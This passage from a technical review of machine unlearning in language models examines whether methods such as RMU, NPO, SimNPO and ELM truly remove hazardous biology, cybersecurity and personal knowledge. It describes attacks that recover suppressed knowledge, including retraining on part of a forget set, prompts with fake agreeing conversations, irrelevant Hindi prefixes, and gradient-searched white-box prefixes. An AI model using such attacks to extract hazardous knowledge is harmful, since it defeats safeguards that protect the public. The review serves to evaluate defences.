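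Using independent facts also allows a larger attack. Most relearning experiments use only a few examples, because with many it is hard to tell whether the model recovered an answer or learned it from the attacker's data. Deeb and Roger could use 628 questions without this problem.

Three of Deeb and Roger's four datasets cover facts that a language model learns in pretraining. The first has questions about the years of major events in the twentieth century. The second comes from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, whose subjects they sorted into ten categories with little overlap, five to forget and five to retain. The third contains 785 of WMDP's 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, because they removed skill questions and anything that looked like a duplicate. Most of the discarded questions were fine, but the strict filter makes it unlikely that one part of the dataset reveals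 the answers to another.

The fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs randomly generated names with random birth years, as in "Aidan Li was born in 1965." No model could have learned these pairings in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. They used gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on false statements, one for each wrong option in the multiple-choice question. All three methods used plain sentences for unlearning, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by making the model bad at one format. They also limited how much damage a method could do, allowing accuracy on the retain set to fall by at most 5% of its original value in the main results.

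They measured the attack's success by

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on the fifth part after unlearning and retraining}}{\text{accuracy on the fifth part after retraining only}}.$$

The model in the denominator gets the same retraining but no unlearning, so improvements from training on the question format don't count towards the attack's success.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three sets of pretraining facts. Lucky guesses raise this number a little. For example, if the original model scored 80% and the attacked model scored 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%. But guessing among four options gives 25% on average, so the attacker would have recovered 45.4 of the 55 points that reflect knowledge, or about 83%.

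The 5% limit doesn't explain the failure. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25%, retraining still brought back many of the dates.

Researchers at Anthropic have since found similar evidence inside 23 models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In 14 of the models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. In several models, resetting a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers the most probable again.

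### Invented birthdays

The results for the birthdays were different. RMU failed again, with a high recovery rate, but the rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, a recovery rate below 35% means that the attacked model answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly. Deeb and Roger also ran the attack on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. They estimate an uncertainty of up to about 5.5 percentage points in their accuracy figures, so the attack's results hardly distinguish the unlearned model from one that had never seen the birthdays.

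Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make the changes easy to reverse. They are tentative because they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

The result also seems fragile. An earlier version of the dataset mistakenly listed a few names more than once with different birthdays, and retraining on that version did recover the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the conclusion for gradient difference and wrong-answer training reversed. They don't explain why a few duplicates made such a difference.

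Alternatively, the birthdays may still have been in the weights, and the attack failed to recover them. A model can suppress historical dates with one general rule, such as getting all dates wrong. If it has to suppress some people's birthdays and not others', retraining on one person's birthday might not recover another's.

To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right. They then froze those layers, which preserved everything they had learned, and applied gradient difference to the second half. The retain set consisted of other invented people's birthdays, so the model couldn't just refuse all questions about birthdays. After unlearning, its accuracy was 35% on the birthdays to forget and 82% on the ones to keep. Retraining quickly raised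 the 35% to 83%.

The attack can therefore recover facts that are hidden separately for each person, at least when they are hidden in this artificial way. This makes it more likely that gradient difference removed the ordinary birthdays rather than hiding them, but doesn't prove it, because the attack might still fail if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model.

### Unlearning in layers

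If retraining recovers unlearned knowledge because a single mechanism suppresses the whole forget set, a developer could try to build several such mechanisms. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) proposed doing this by unlearning the forget set in stages.

Suppose the forget set has three parts, A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. It ends up forgetting the same material as it would after ordinary unlearning. But in the first stage it had to block A without blocking B, so it should have a mechanism that applies only to A. An attacker who retrains on B would remove whatever suppresses B but leave the mechanism that blocks A in place.

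Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this on facts that Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, learned in pretraining. Their attacker retrained the model either on multiple-choice questions, as Deeb and Roger's did, or on raw text covering the same material. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on part A after the attacker retrained it on parts B and C. Guessing would give 25%.

| Facts | Attacker's training data | RMU | Layered RMU |
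|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions | 43 | 34 |
| WMDP | Raw text | 54 | 47 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 52 | 32 |
| MMLU | Raw text | 65 | 55 |
| Historical years | Multiple-choice questions | 62 | 43 |
| Historical years | Raw text | 59 | 32 |

Layering helped against multiple-choice retraining, but retraining on raw text undid much of the benefit on WMDP and MMLU. Changing only the format of the training data raised the attacker's MMLU score from 32% to 55%. Some of that increase might be new learning, because Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues split each dataset at random, and a text about one chemistry question can help answer another.

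Raw text was the weaker attack on the historical years, raising accuracy on part A only from 29% to 32%. A real attacker can try both formats and keep the better result. Against such an attacker, layering lowered the score by 7 points on WMDP, 10 on MMLU and 19 on the years, which are the most isolated facts of the three.

However, with RMU, layering mainly protects the parts that the developer unlearns first. When the attacker had parts A and B of WMDP and wanted part C, layered RMU did no better than ordinary RMU against retraining on multiple-choice questions (the attacker scored 49% and 48%, respectively) and worse against retraining on raw text (56% and 51%). A hospital that doesn't know which records a former clerk kept can't make sure to unlearn the others first. Layering protected the parts more evenly with SimNPO, the variant of NPO. In the same test, layering lowered the attacker's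 score from 57% to 43% with multiple-choice questions and from 53% to 40% with raw text.

Layering also takes more computation and careful tuning at every stage. The model has to learn to distinguish each part from every other, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts.

### What tests on invented people can show

Like the facts in Random Birthdays, TOFU's facts about fictitious authors come from fine-tuning. If Deeb and Roger's result holds more generally, a method can do well on TOFU and still fail on anything the model learned in pretraining. In their experiments, gradient difference did well on birthdays but failed on historical dates against the same attack. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing unlearning on pretraining facts.

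A bad result on TOFU is more informative, since a method that can't remove a recently added fact seems unlikely to do better with an old one. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst appear to have found such a result, which Microsoft announced on 30 November 2026 in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Hughes, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered facts "in up to 84.3% of tests."

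The number comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues), which appeared in August 2026. The researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B about all 200 TOFU authors and then applied several unlearning methods. They attacked the models produced by four of these methods: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. The attacks covered only 40 questions about two authors.

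The attacker had only black-box access. A second language model wrote the prompts in eight styles, including role-play, claims of authority and fake system instructions, and rewrote the ones that failed. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

The 84.3% is the success rate for RMU, averaged over the eight styles. The rate was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO and 75.3% for AltPO. Before any unlearning, it was 87.5%, so by this measure unlearning had achieved very little. The plainest style only told the model to answer from its training data and give the full facts, and it succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so elaborate tricks weren't necessary.

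Three of the four methods had scored above 0.91 out of 1 on forget quality, TOFU's own measure. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the authors, so a high value means only that the test found no clear difference, which is easy to achieve with 40 questions.

The 84.3% figure has its own problems, mostly because of the judge. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the other three, the judge gave 0.739 to a reply that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. RMU's figure looks especially doubtful. Two of the three RMU replies in the hand-checked sample described a novelist as a writer of programming books. They scored 0.189 and 0.213, and the higher-scoring one counted as a leak.

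Some answers are also easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which a prompt got a SimNPO model to reveal the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City. A model never trained on facts about him might give the same answer. The study doesn't report how often such a model would pass the judge's threshold, a control that Deeb and Roger ran for their birthday facts. Other replies are much harder to explain as guesses. For example, the AltPO model correctly named the Prix Goncourt as a prize the same author had won.

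The attacker also had help that a real one would lack, because the judge knew the answers and could tell it which prompts to rewrite. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme case of such help, tested on TOFU. Soft token attacks use the answer to guide a search over a model's numerical inputs instead of over words. They could get a model to output any information at all, so their success doesn't show that the model had stored it. This is much less of a worry for Gupta and colleagues' attacker, which had to use ordinary words, but the judge's help is another reason to want the missing control.

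When Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. The two rates aren't comparable, because this test used plain questions instead of attacks and measured leaks differently, by word overlap with the correct answer.

Even if these problems weaken the evidence considerably, the study suggests that unlearning may fail to remove a fact that was added late. This doesn't contradict Deeb and Roger, who used different methods on the birthdays and found that RMU failed there too. The facts also differ, since a birthday is a single number attached to a name, while many of the questions about a TOFU author concern related things, such as themes and style.

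Other work suggests that standard tests are too easy to pass. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues found that information that seems gone when a model gives its most likely answer reliably reappears when they sample many answers. Shankar and colleagues point out that TOFU and WMDP use fixed prompts, whereas an attacker who knows the unlearning method can design prompts to defeat it.

### How often the model saw the fact

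The date of a famous event probably appears many more times in a model's training data than a birthday added during brief fine-tuning, so the two facts differ in frequency as well as in when the model learned them. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested whether frequency by itself affects unlearning.

The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating those of about a sixth of the people ten times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the models could answer questions about both groups about equally well. They then applied gradient ascent, with a retain set, to questions about one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer.

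Unlearning worked equally well for both groups when measured by questions alone. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for each group. But when the model had to continue the beginning of a biography, accuracy was about 20 points higher for the frequent people than for the rare ones. Facts about the frequent people had survived in a form that the forget set didn't cover. The gap between answering questions and completing biographies was wider in larger models.

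Training the models to say "I don't know" was the least thorough method. Accuracy on the biographies never fell below 98% for either group.

Varied wording may be part of the explanation, along with frequency. The researchers picked a template at random each time a biography appeared, so facts about the more frequent people also appeared in more varied wording, which on its own helps a model learn. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, though they usually occur together in real text anyway.

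Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern with real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data is public. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared close together in that data. The common facts in their test were at least 100 times as frequent as the rare ones. For a similar loss of general ability, the model forgot the rare facts more thoroughly, and it often continued to answer questions about the common ones. Where it stopped answering, it could still recognize the right answer in a true-or-false test, on which its performance stayed at 99% or higher.

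Deeb and Roger's contrast may have another explanation. The birthdays may have been easy to remove because the model had seen them relatively few times and in few wordings, rather than because it learned them last. If so, a pretraining fact that appeared on only one web page might be about as easy to remove as an invented birthday. Running Deeb and Roger's attack on facts sorted by frequency would help settle this, but nobody has done so. The answer matters for privacy because a private person's phone number is usually rare in the training data, while much of the biology that a weapon-maker needs is common in textbooks.

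### Typical and unusual data

Gradient ascent also does more damage when the text to forget resembles text that the model needs. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, using a small model that translates between English and German. They added ordinary sentence pairs and random strings of ten letters and digits to its training set. The model saw some examples of each kind once, some ten times and some a hundred times. They then used gradient ascent, without a retain set, to remove one group of 512 examples at a time.

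To measure what was left, they compared the model's loss on a forgotten example $x$, written $\ell_\theta(x)$, with its loss on $n$ similar examples $r_1, \dots, r_n$ that it had never seen:

$$g(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+\ell_\theta(r_j)/\ell_\theta(x)}.$$

For a random string, this is about one half if the model finds $x$ as surprising as the unseen strings, and close to zero if it has memorized $x$. They then compared the unlearned weights $\theta_U$ with the weights $\theta_{-F}$ of a model that never trained on the example:

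$$\text{exposure}(x) = \log_2 \mathbb{E}[g(x;\theta_{-F})] - \log_2 \mathbb{E}[g(x;\theta_U)].$$

An exposure of zero means the two models are indistinguishable by this measure. An exposure of 1 means $g$ is half as large in the unlearned model, so the example is still more familiar to that model than it should be.

The ordinary sentences lost their exposure quickly, but the model's translations got much worse. Unlearning the random strings barely changed translation quality, but their average exposure was still above 1 after one pass through the forget set. They needed more steps, although the overall trade-off was better.

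Baluta and colleagues explain the difference by how far the forgetting spreads. When they unlearned one group of ordinary sentences, the model also forgot similar sentences from its training data that weren't in the forget set. Unlearning one random string had less effect on the others, because random strings have almost nothing in common.

This experiment measured damage and familiarity but didn't test whether retraining could recover the data. The model was also small, and, as Baluta and colleagues suggest, a retain set would probably have limited the harm to its translations. Still, passwords and account numbers look a lot like random strings, so a developer can probably push hard to remove them without ruining the model. A paper on how a virus spreads between cells looks like thousands of other biology papers, so pushing hard to remove it would probably also damage knowledge that a medical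 student needs from the model.

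## Dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge under questioning

When a developer wants a model to forget a whole subject, such as how to make viruses more dangerous, the forget set can only be a sample of that subject, so the developer must also measure how much of the rest disappeared. Most researchers use the WMDP benchmark from Li and colleagues for this.

### What WMDP contains

The revised version of WMDP has 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry), down from 4,157 in the first release. Academics and consultants wrote the questions by working out what an attacker would need to know at each stage of an attack. Writing them cost over $200,000. The biology questions cover subjects such as past weapons programmes and research that made pathogens more transmissible. More than 60% of the cybersecurity questions are about finding flaws in software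 and preparing to exploit them, which includes reading program code and network traffic.

Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels. The bottom level is textbook material that a model should keep, and the top is directly dangerous information, such as a recipe for smallpox. WMDP tests the level in between. They argue that nobody can use the top level without knowing much of the middle one. For example, someone designing a new virus would draw on published research into enhancing existing ones, so a model that has lost that research should be less help with the design. Some questions are only distantly related to weapons, such as one about which of four substances is not an ingredient of common whooping-cough vaccines.

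A low score is therefore supposed to mean that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model that scores high isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

Li and colleagues checked part of this argument using 122 questions that they had removed while writing the biology section because they were too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these questions was about the same as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the forgetting extended to more hazardous material. But the private questions came from the same writers in the same format, and answering them is very different from helping someone in a laboratory.

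### What RMU did in each domain

Li and colleagues applied RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on forget texts, to three models. The table shows their percentage accuracy before and after. Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. MMLU is the general exam, and the last three rows are individual subjects from it.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
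| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU overall | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU did much better than the alternatives at the time. SCRUB, one of three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr, left biology accuracy at 43.8% and cut the model's score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43, while RMU lowered that score only to 7.10.

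Generalizing from the forget set to the WMDP questions was probably easier in biology, because the biology forget set included the papers the question writers had used. For the cybersecurity forget set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had a language model pick out the relevant passages.

The chemistry scores hardly changed because Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry. They were unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. The scores show that RMU mostly spares knowledge of hazardous subjects it isn't aimed at. A developer who follows this method therefore releases a model with its hazardous chemistry knowledge intact, and the experiment did not test whether RMU could remove it.

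Unlearning mainly damaged knowledge closely related to the hazardous material. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell to about chance in two of the models, although those questions are introductory. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts on ordinary biology and computing, but found that RMU worked better with unrelated encyclopedia text, because training on similar material could bring back the forgotten knowledge. As a result, the models were not trained to distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

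### Rephrasing, examples and token probabilities

In one of the earliest tests of whether simple prompting could undo unlearning, Doshi and Stickland (2024) reported in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that rewording a question could raise accuracy more than tenfold. They tested RMU and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on retain text. Their attacker had only black-box access and used no automated search. It put five solved exam questions from another subject before the real one, translated the question, turned it into a poem, or replaced its technical terms with everyday words.

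Many of the unlearned models' replies weren't answers, and Doshi and Stickland counted these as wrong. They also reported accuracy on only the questions the model answered. The table gives both percentages, first for the plain question and then for whichever rewording worked best.

| Domain and model | Plain, all questions | Plain, answered only | Reworded, all questions | Reworded, answered only |
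|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama with LLMU | 3.0 | 59.4 | 37.4 | 48.6 |
| Biology, Llama with RMU | 10.8 | 29.6 | 21.3 | 30.4 |
| Biology, Zephyr with LLMU | 18.5 | 68.9 | 25.4 | 33.3 |
| Biology, Zephyr with RMU | 14.6 | 39.1 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama with LLMU | 1.0 | 51.4 | 17.8 | 46.8 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama with RMU | 6.0 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 27.4 |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr with LLMU | 14.3 | 64.2 | 14.3 | 64.2 |
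| Cybersecurity, Zephyr with RMU | 10.6 | 39.8 | 24.1 | 37.3 |

The largest increase, from 1.0% to 17.8%, still left accuracy below chance. The Llama model with LLMU answered about 2% of the cybersecurity questions in their plain form and about 38% after they were translated into Farsi, but its accuracy on the questions it answered did not rise. The translation made the model answer more often without revealing knowledge that the plain questions had failed to elicit.

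The LLMU models clearly still had a lot of the knowledge, since their answers to plain questions were right 51% to 69% of the time. These figures may be slightly too high, because a model might answer mainly the easier questions. With RMU the figure was 30% to 40%, and rewording the questions never raised it by more than one percentage point. Doshi and Stickland had suspected that technical vocabulary triggers the suppression. Removing that vocabulary was the most effective rewording for one RMU model, Llama on cybersecurity, but even then its answers were barely better than chance.

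Doshi and Stickland tested the Zephyr model with RMU that Li and colleagues had released. Li and colleagues reported that it scored 31.2% on biology, while Doshi and Stickland reported 14.6%. Most of the gap comes from scoring. Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model scored highest as its answer, so it always gave one. In Doshi and Stickland's test, the model left some questions unanswered, and giving it a 25% chance on each of those raises its score to about 30%.

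An attacker with access to token probabilities can read the letters in the same way. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared answers read from the probabilities with answers read from the text, using the biology questions and eight unlearning methods. The two gave similar results once malformed replies were credited with 25%. So an attacker learns little more from the probabilities than from the text, and bad formatting in the RMU model's replies wasn't hiding good answers. Only about 40% of that model's replies were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct.

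Jang and colleagues also tried rewordings like Doshi and Stickland's. RMU and two other methods resisted these rewordings while keeping most of the model's general ability. Four more methods also resisted them but damaged the model's general ability more, which may partly explain their resistance.

The exception was ELM, a method that trains a model to write about a subject as a novice would. Putting irrelevant Hindi text before the English question raised the accuracy of the ELM-trained Zephyr model from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. A probe on the model's activations could then recover the answers too, though it had found little after the question alone. Adding the Hindi text requires no technical skill or knowledge of biology.

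### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

A score near 25% shows that a model no longer picks the right letter when asked directly, but it can overstate how much the model has forgotten. A model that always picks A also scores about 25%, whatever it knows. The average can also hide a different prompt that works much better, as it did for ELM. And an attacker wants an explanation, which the model may be able to write even if it can't choose between four options.

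Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared multiple-choice answers with written answers for twelve unlearning methods, using the biology questions and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. They measured whether a written answer supported the one the original model would have given. Models unlearned with RMU and NPO could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but differ a lot on this measure, with NPO revealing less of the original model's knowledge. This was partly because NPO damaged the model's ability to write. NPO scored much lower than RMU on following instructions and solving arithmetic problems, but about the same on multiple-choice tests of general ability, so those tests can miss this damage.

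Multiple-choice questions can also understate forgetting. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" may still give the correct letter the highest score when a researcher compares only the four letters. Fan and colleagues found that methods that teach this reply look poor on multiple-choice questions, but that some look considerably better on written answers.

Accuracy on direct multiple-choice questions is still the usual test. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses accuracy on WMDP and MMLU to judge how well unlearning prevents malicious use.

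### Attacks and boundary questions

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, August 2026) introduced WMDP++, an extension of the WMDP benchmark. It keeps the WMDP questions and adds two measurements: accuracy on those questions under attack, and accuracy on "boundary" questions, which are safe but close in subject to the hazardous ones.

The headline figure is the highest accuracy that any of three kinds of attack reaches. Two need only black-box access. One puts a fake conversation before the question, in which the model has already agreed to answer anything, and the other leads up to the question over several turns. The third needs white-box access, with the weights of both the unlearned model and the original. It uses the model's gradients to search for text that, placed before a question, makes the internal activations resemble those of the original model. The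 search also uses WMDP questions that the original model got right and the unlearned one got wrong.

Diamant and colleagues dropped a fourth attack, in which a second language model wrote the prompts, because those prompts kept including hints about the answer. They could not tell whether the target model's answers came from its own knowledge or from the hints.

Each domain has 100 boundary questions. GPT-5.2, a language model, sorted the WMDP questions into 25 categories per domain and wrote four safe questions for each category. Three language models reviewed all the safe questions, but a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones.

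The table shows percentage accuracy for biology. The black-box column gives the result of the better of the two conversation attacks. OrthoGrad is a gradient method that removes the part of each unlearning step that would interfere with the retain set.

| Model and method | Direct | Black-box attack | White-box attack | Boundary | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69 | – | – | 100 | 60 |
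| RMU | 25 | 26 | 28 | 26 | 40 |
| ELM | 33 | 26 | 49 | 48 | 54 |
| NPO | 29 | 25 | 54 | 36 | 49 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 25 | 60 | 29 | 37 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 25 | 62 | 38 | 54 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 66 | – | – | 98 | 59 |
| RMU | 32 | 31 | 36 | 47 | 58 |
| ELM | 27 | 54 | 49 | 28 | 53 |
| NPO | 25 | 27 | 52 | 26 | 42 |
| SimNPO | 46 | 34 | 41 | 67 | 47 |
| OrthoGrad | 31 | 30 | 47 | 36 | 53 |

RMU and SimNPO look the same when Llama is asked direct questions. Under the white-box attack, RMU's score stays at 28% but SimNPO's rises to 60%, close to the original model's 69%. The SimNPO model still contained the knowledge, and a suitable piece of text brought out most of it without retraining.

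RMU resisted attack, but it also removed much of the model's harmless knowledge. The model's score on the safe boundary questions fell from 100% to 26%, which is about chance. Its accuracy on high-school and college biology fell from 75% to 38%, and its MMLU score fell by 20 points. Resistance to an attack that seeks expert virology is not very impressive when the model has also lost most of its school biology.

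More damage did not always make a model more robust, though. SimNPO damaged the Llama model about as much, and the attack still worked. On Zephyr, RMU was again the hardest to attack, but it kept more boundary knowledge than any other method except SimNPO, and MMLU fell by only one point. RMU's settings may explain much of the difference between the two models. Diamant and colleagues used the weights that Li and colleagues had released for Zephyr, but trained their own for Llama and set a parameter they call α to 5. If this is the α in RMU's loss, which weights the retain set, it is far below the 350 to 1,600 that Li and colleagues used.

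Even in the better Zephyr result, the model lost the ability to answer about half of the boundary questions, but a developer who looked only at MMLU would have seen almost no decline in performance.

The boundary questions are supposed to be expert-level, yet a small model from 2024 answered all 100 biology questions correctly while getting only 75% on school and college biology. The questions are probably easy, or their wrong options are easy to spot. With 100 questions, differences of less than about ten points also mean little. But a fall from 100% to 26% is much too large for these problems to explain.

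Like the hazardous knowledge, some of the harmless virology knowledge at the boundary may be suppressed rather than lost. In Zephyr unlearned with ELM, showing the model other boundary questions with their answers beforehand raised its boundary score from 28% to 93%. Showing it school and college biology questions with answers raised its score on the hazardous questions from 27% to 56%.

For the other four methods, solved examples lowered the boundary score. On Zephyr, a few examples reduced RMU's score from 47% to about 25% and SimNPO's from 67% to 25%. This matters for legitimate users, because a student who asks one question about viruses will often ask several.

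### With and without the weights

Most of the successful attacks in WMDP++ depend on white-box access. Without such access, no method on the Llama model scored above 26% under attack, so the contrast between RMU and SimNPO disappears. Diamant and colleagues conclude that the models are relatively safe from attackers who lack full access.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. On Llama, the black-box attacks usually lowered accuracy, and several of the scores are almost identical, at 24.67% or 24.74%, as you'd expect if the model had started to give the same letter every time. Solved examples produced exactly the same scores, so perhaps any text before the question has this effect. Diamant and colleagues also don't report how the original models scored under these attacks. A conversation that makes the model choose the same letter every time doesn't show what a more careful attacker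 could learn.

An attacker may also be able to use a white-box attack without having the unlearned weights. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, searched for text that made a model reveal facts it had unlearned with NPO. Text found using the original model, from before unlearning, worked almost as well as text found using the unlearned model, and sometimes slightly better. An attacker could therefore prepare prompts on a public model and use them against a company's unlearned version through a chat window. But these were facts about real people and their works, and nobody has shown that the attack works for hazardous biology. It also requires the original model to be public, which the strongest commercial models rarely are.

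The ranking of methods is also uncertain. Fan and colleagues used the same white-box attack on biology questions and found that NPO and SimNPO generally resisted it better than RMU, the opposite of the result in WMDP++. They suggest that the NPO-related methods had damaged the model's ability to produce answers at all. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different settings, and RMU did unusually heavy damage to the Llama model in WMDP++. That damage can't fully explain the disagreement, because RMU also did better than NPO on Zephyr, where it did much less damage. A developer can't assume that the method that did best in either study will be the safest choice for another model.

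### Biology compared with cybersecurity

Attacks raise accuracy by far fewer percentage points on cybersecurity than on biology. After Llama was unlearned with OrthoGrad, the white-box attack raised biology accuracy from 27% to 62%, but cybersecurity accuracy only from 28% to 40%. The original Llama model scored just 44% on cybersecurity, so there was less knowledge to recover.

One can allow for this by asking what share of the original model's advantage over guessing is still available to an attacker:

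$$\text{share available} = \frac{\text{highest accuracy after unlearning} - 25}{\text{original accuracy} - 25}.$$

For OrthoGrad, this gives 37 of 44 points (85%) in biology and 15 of 19 (77%) in cybersecurity. The next table does the same for every method in WMDP++. It counts the direct question as well as the attacks, since an attacker can always ask directly.

| Method | Llama, biology | Llama, cybersecurity | Zephyr, biology | Zephyr, cybersecurity |
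|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7% | 8% | 28% | 41% |
| ELM | 55% | 40% | 71% | 59% |
| NPO | 66% | 86% | 65% | 71% |
| SimNPO | 80% | 70% | 50% | 54% |
| OrthoGrad | 85% | 77% | 55% | 56% |
| Average | 59% | 56% | 54% | 56% |

Cybersecurity no longer appears to have an advantage. Individual methods differ in no consistent direction, and one point of accuracy in cybersecurity changes the share by five or six points. The 2024 results look similar. By the same measure, RMU left 11% to 18% of the biology advantage and 16% to 21% of the cybersecurity advantage on direct questions.

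RMU's 8% for cybersecurity on Llama is not a success, because the model's MMLU score had fallen to 23%, worse than guessing. NPO did the least damage to the Llama model's boundary knowledge in cybersecurity, leaving it at 77%, but it barely unlearned anything. The model still scored 36% on direct questions and 42% under an attack, which was almost its original score.

These results do not show that the two kinds of knowledge are equally easy to remove. The forget sets came from different sources, and papers about viruses have a more distinctive vocabulary than passages of code. The cybersecurity questions also test a mix of facts and skill. Most importantly, these small models did poorly on the cybersecurity questions even before unlearning. A 19-point drop in a weak model is weak evidence about whether unlearning could stop a strong one from finding flaws in real software.

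### Compared with training a model to refuse

Shankar and colleagues argue that true forgetting is the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge. That standard is reasonable for models with published weights, but it seems too strict for models that users can reach only through a chat window. There, the usual alternative is refusal training, and a defence is worth having if it makes answers substantially harder to get.

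Li and colleagues tested this on Yi-34B, which had refusal training. They took one question from each domain, reworded it so that the model would refuse, and ran an automated search for text that would make it answer. Before RMU, the search succeeded in under 50 steps. After RMU, it produced only gibberish, even after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a powerful graphics processor.

This large difference fits Li and colleagues' argument that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge a model has lost. But they tried only two questions, using a search designed to overcome refusals. The white-box attack in WMDP++, which was designed for unlearned models, recovered a great deal from most of them.

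There is fairly good evidence that RMU withstands an attacker who can only type questions. Studies by different researchers tried rewording, translation, solved examples, fake conversations and token probabilities, and none of these recovered much hazardous biology knowledge. ELM's failures show that a developer can't assume every unlearning method will hold up this well. RMU protects far less against an attacker who can retrain the model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its accuracy recovered.

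Virologists and security professionals with good reasons to ask are among the people RMU most reliably stops. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that a company serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. This would give vaccine researchers back the boundary knowledge that RMU destroys, but it works only if the company keeps both sets of weights private.

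## Relearning from a little training data

Deeb and Roger's attacker had four-fifths of the forget set, far more than most real attackers could get. A relearning attack needs much less. The attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on a little data and recovers knowledge that the data doesn't contain. The data may be a small part of the forget set, public text on the same subject, or unrelated text.

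### A small part of the forget set

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an attacker some of the forget set but held back everything that mentioned the answer. In one experiment in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, they took Phi-1.5, a small model that had learned about TOFU's fictitious authors, and used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of them. They chose one book by each author as the secret and let the attacker train only on questions about the same authors that didn't name that book. When asked to continue a list of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's books, the unlearned model gave a wrong title, "Tensor Law". After training on questions that mentioned only a different book of his, it gave the right one, "Le Petit Sultan".

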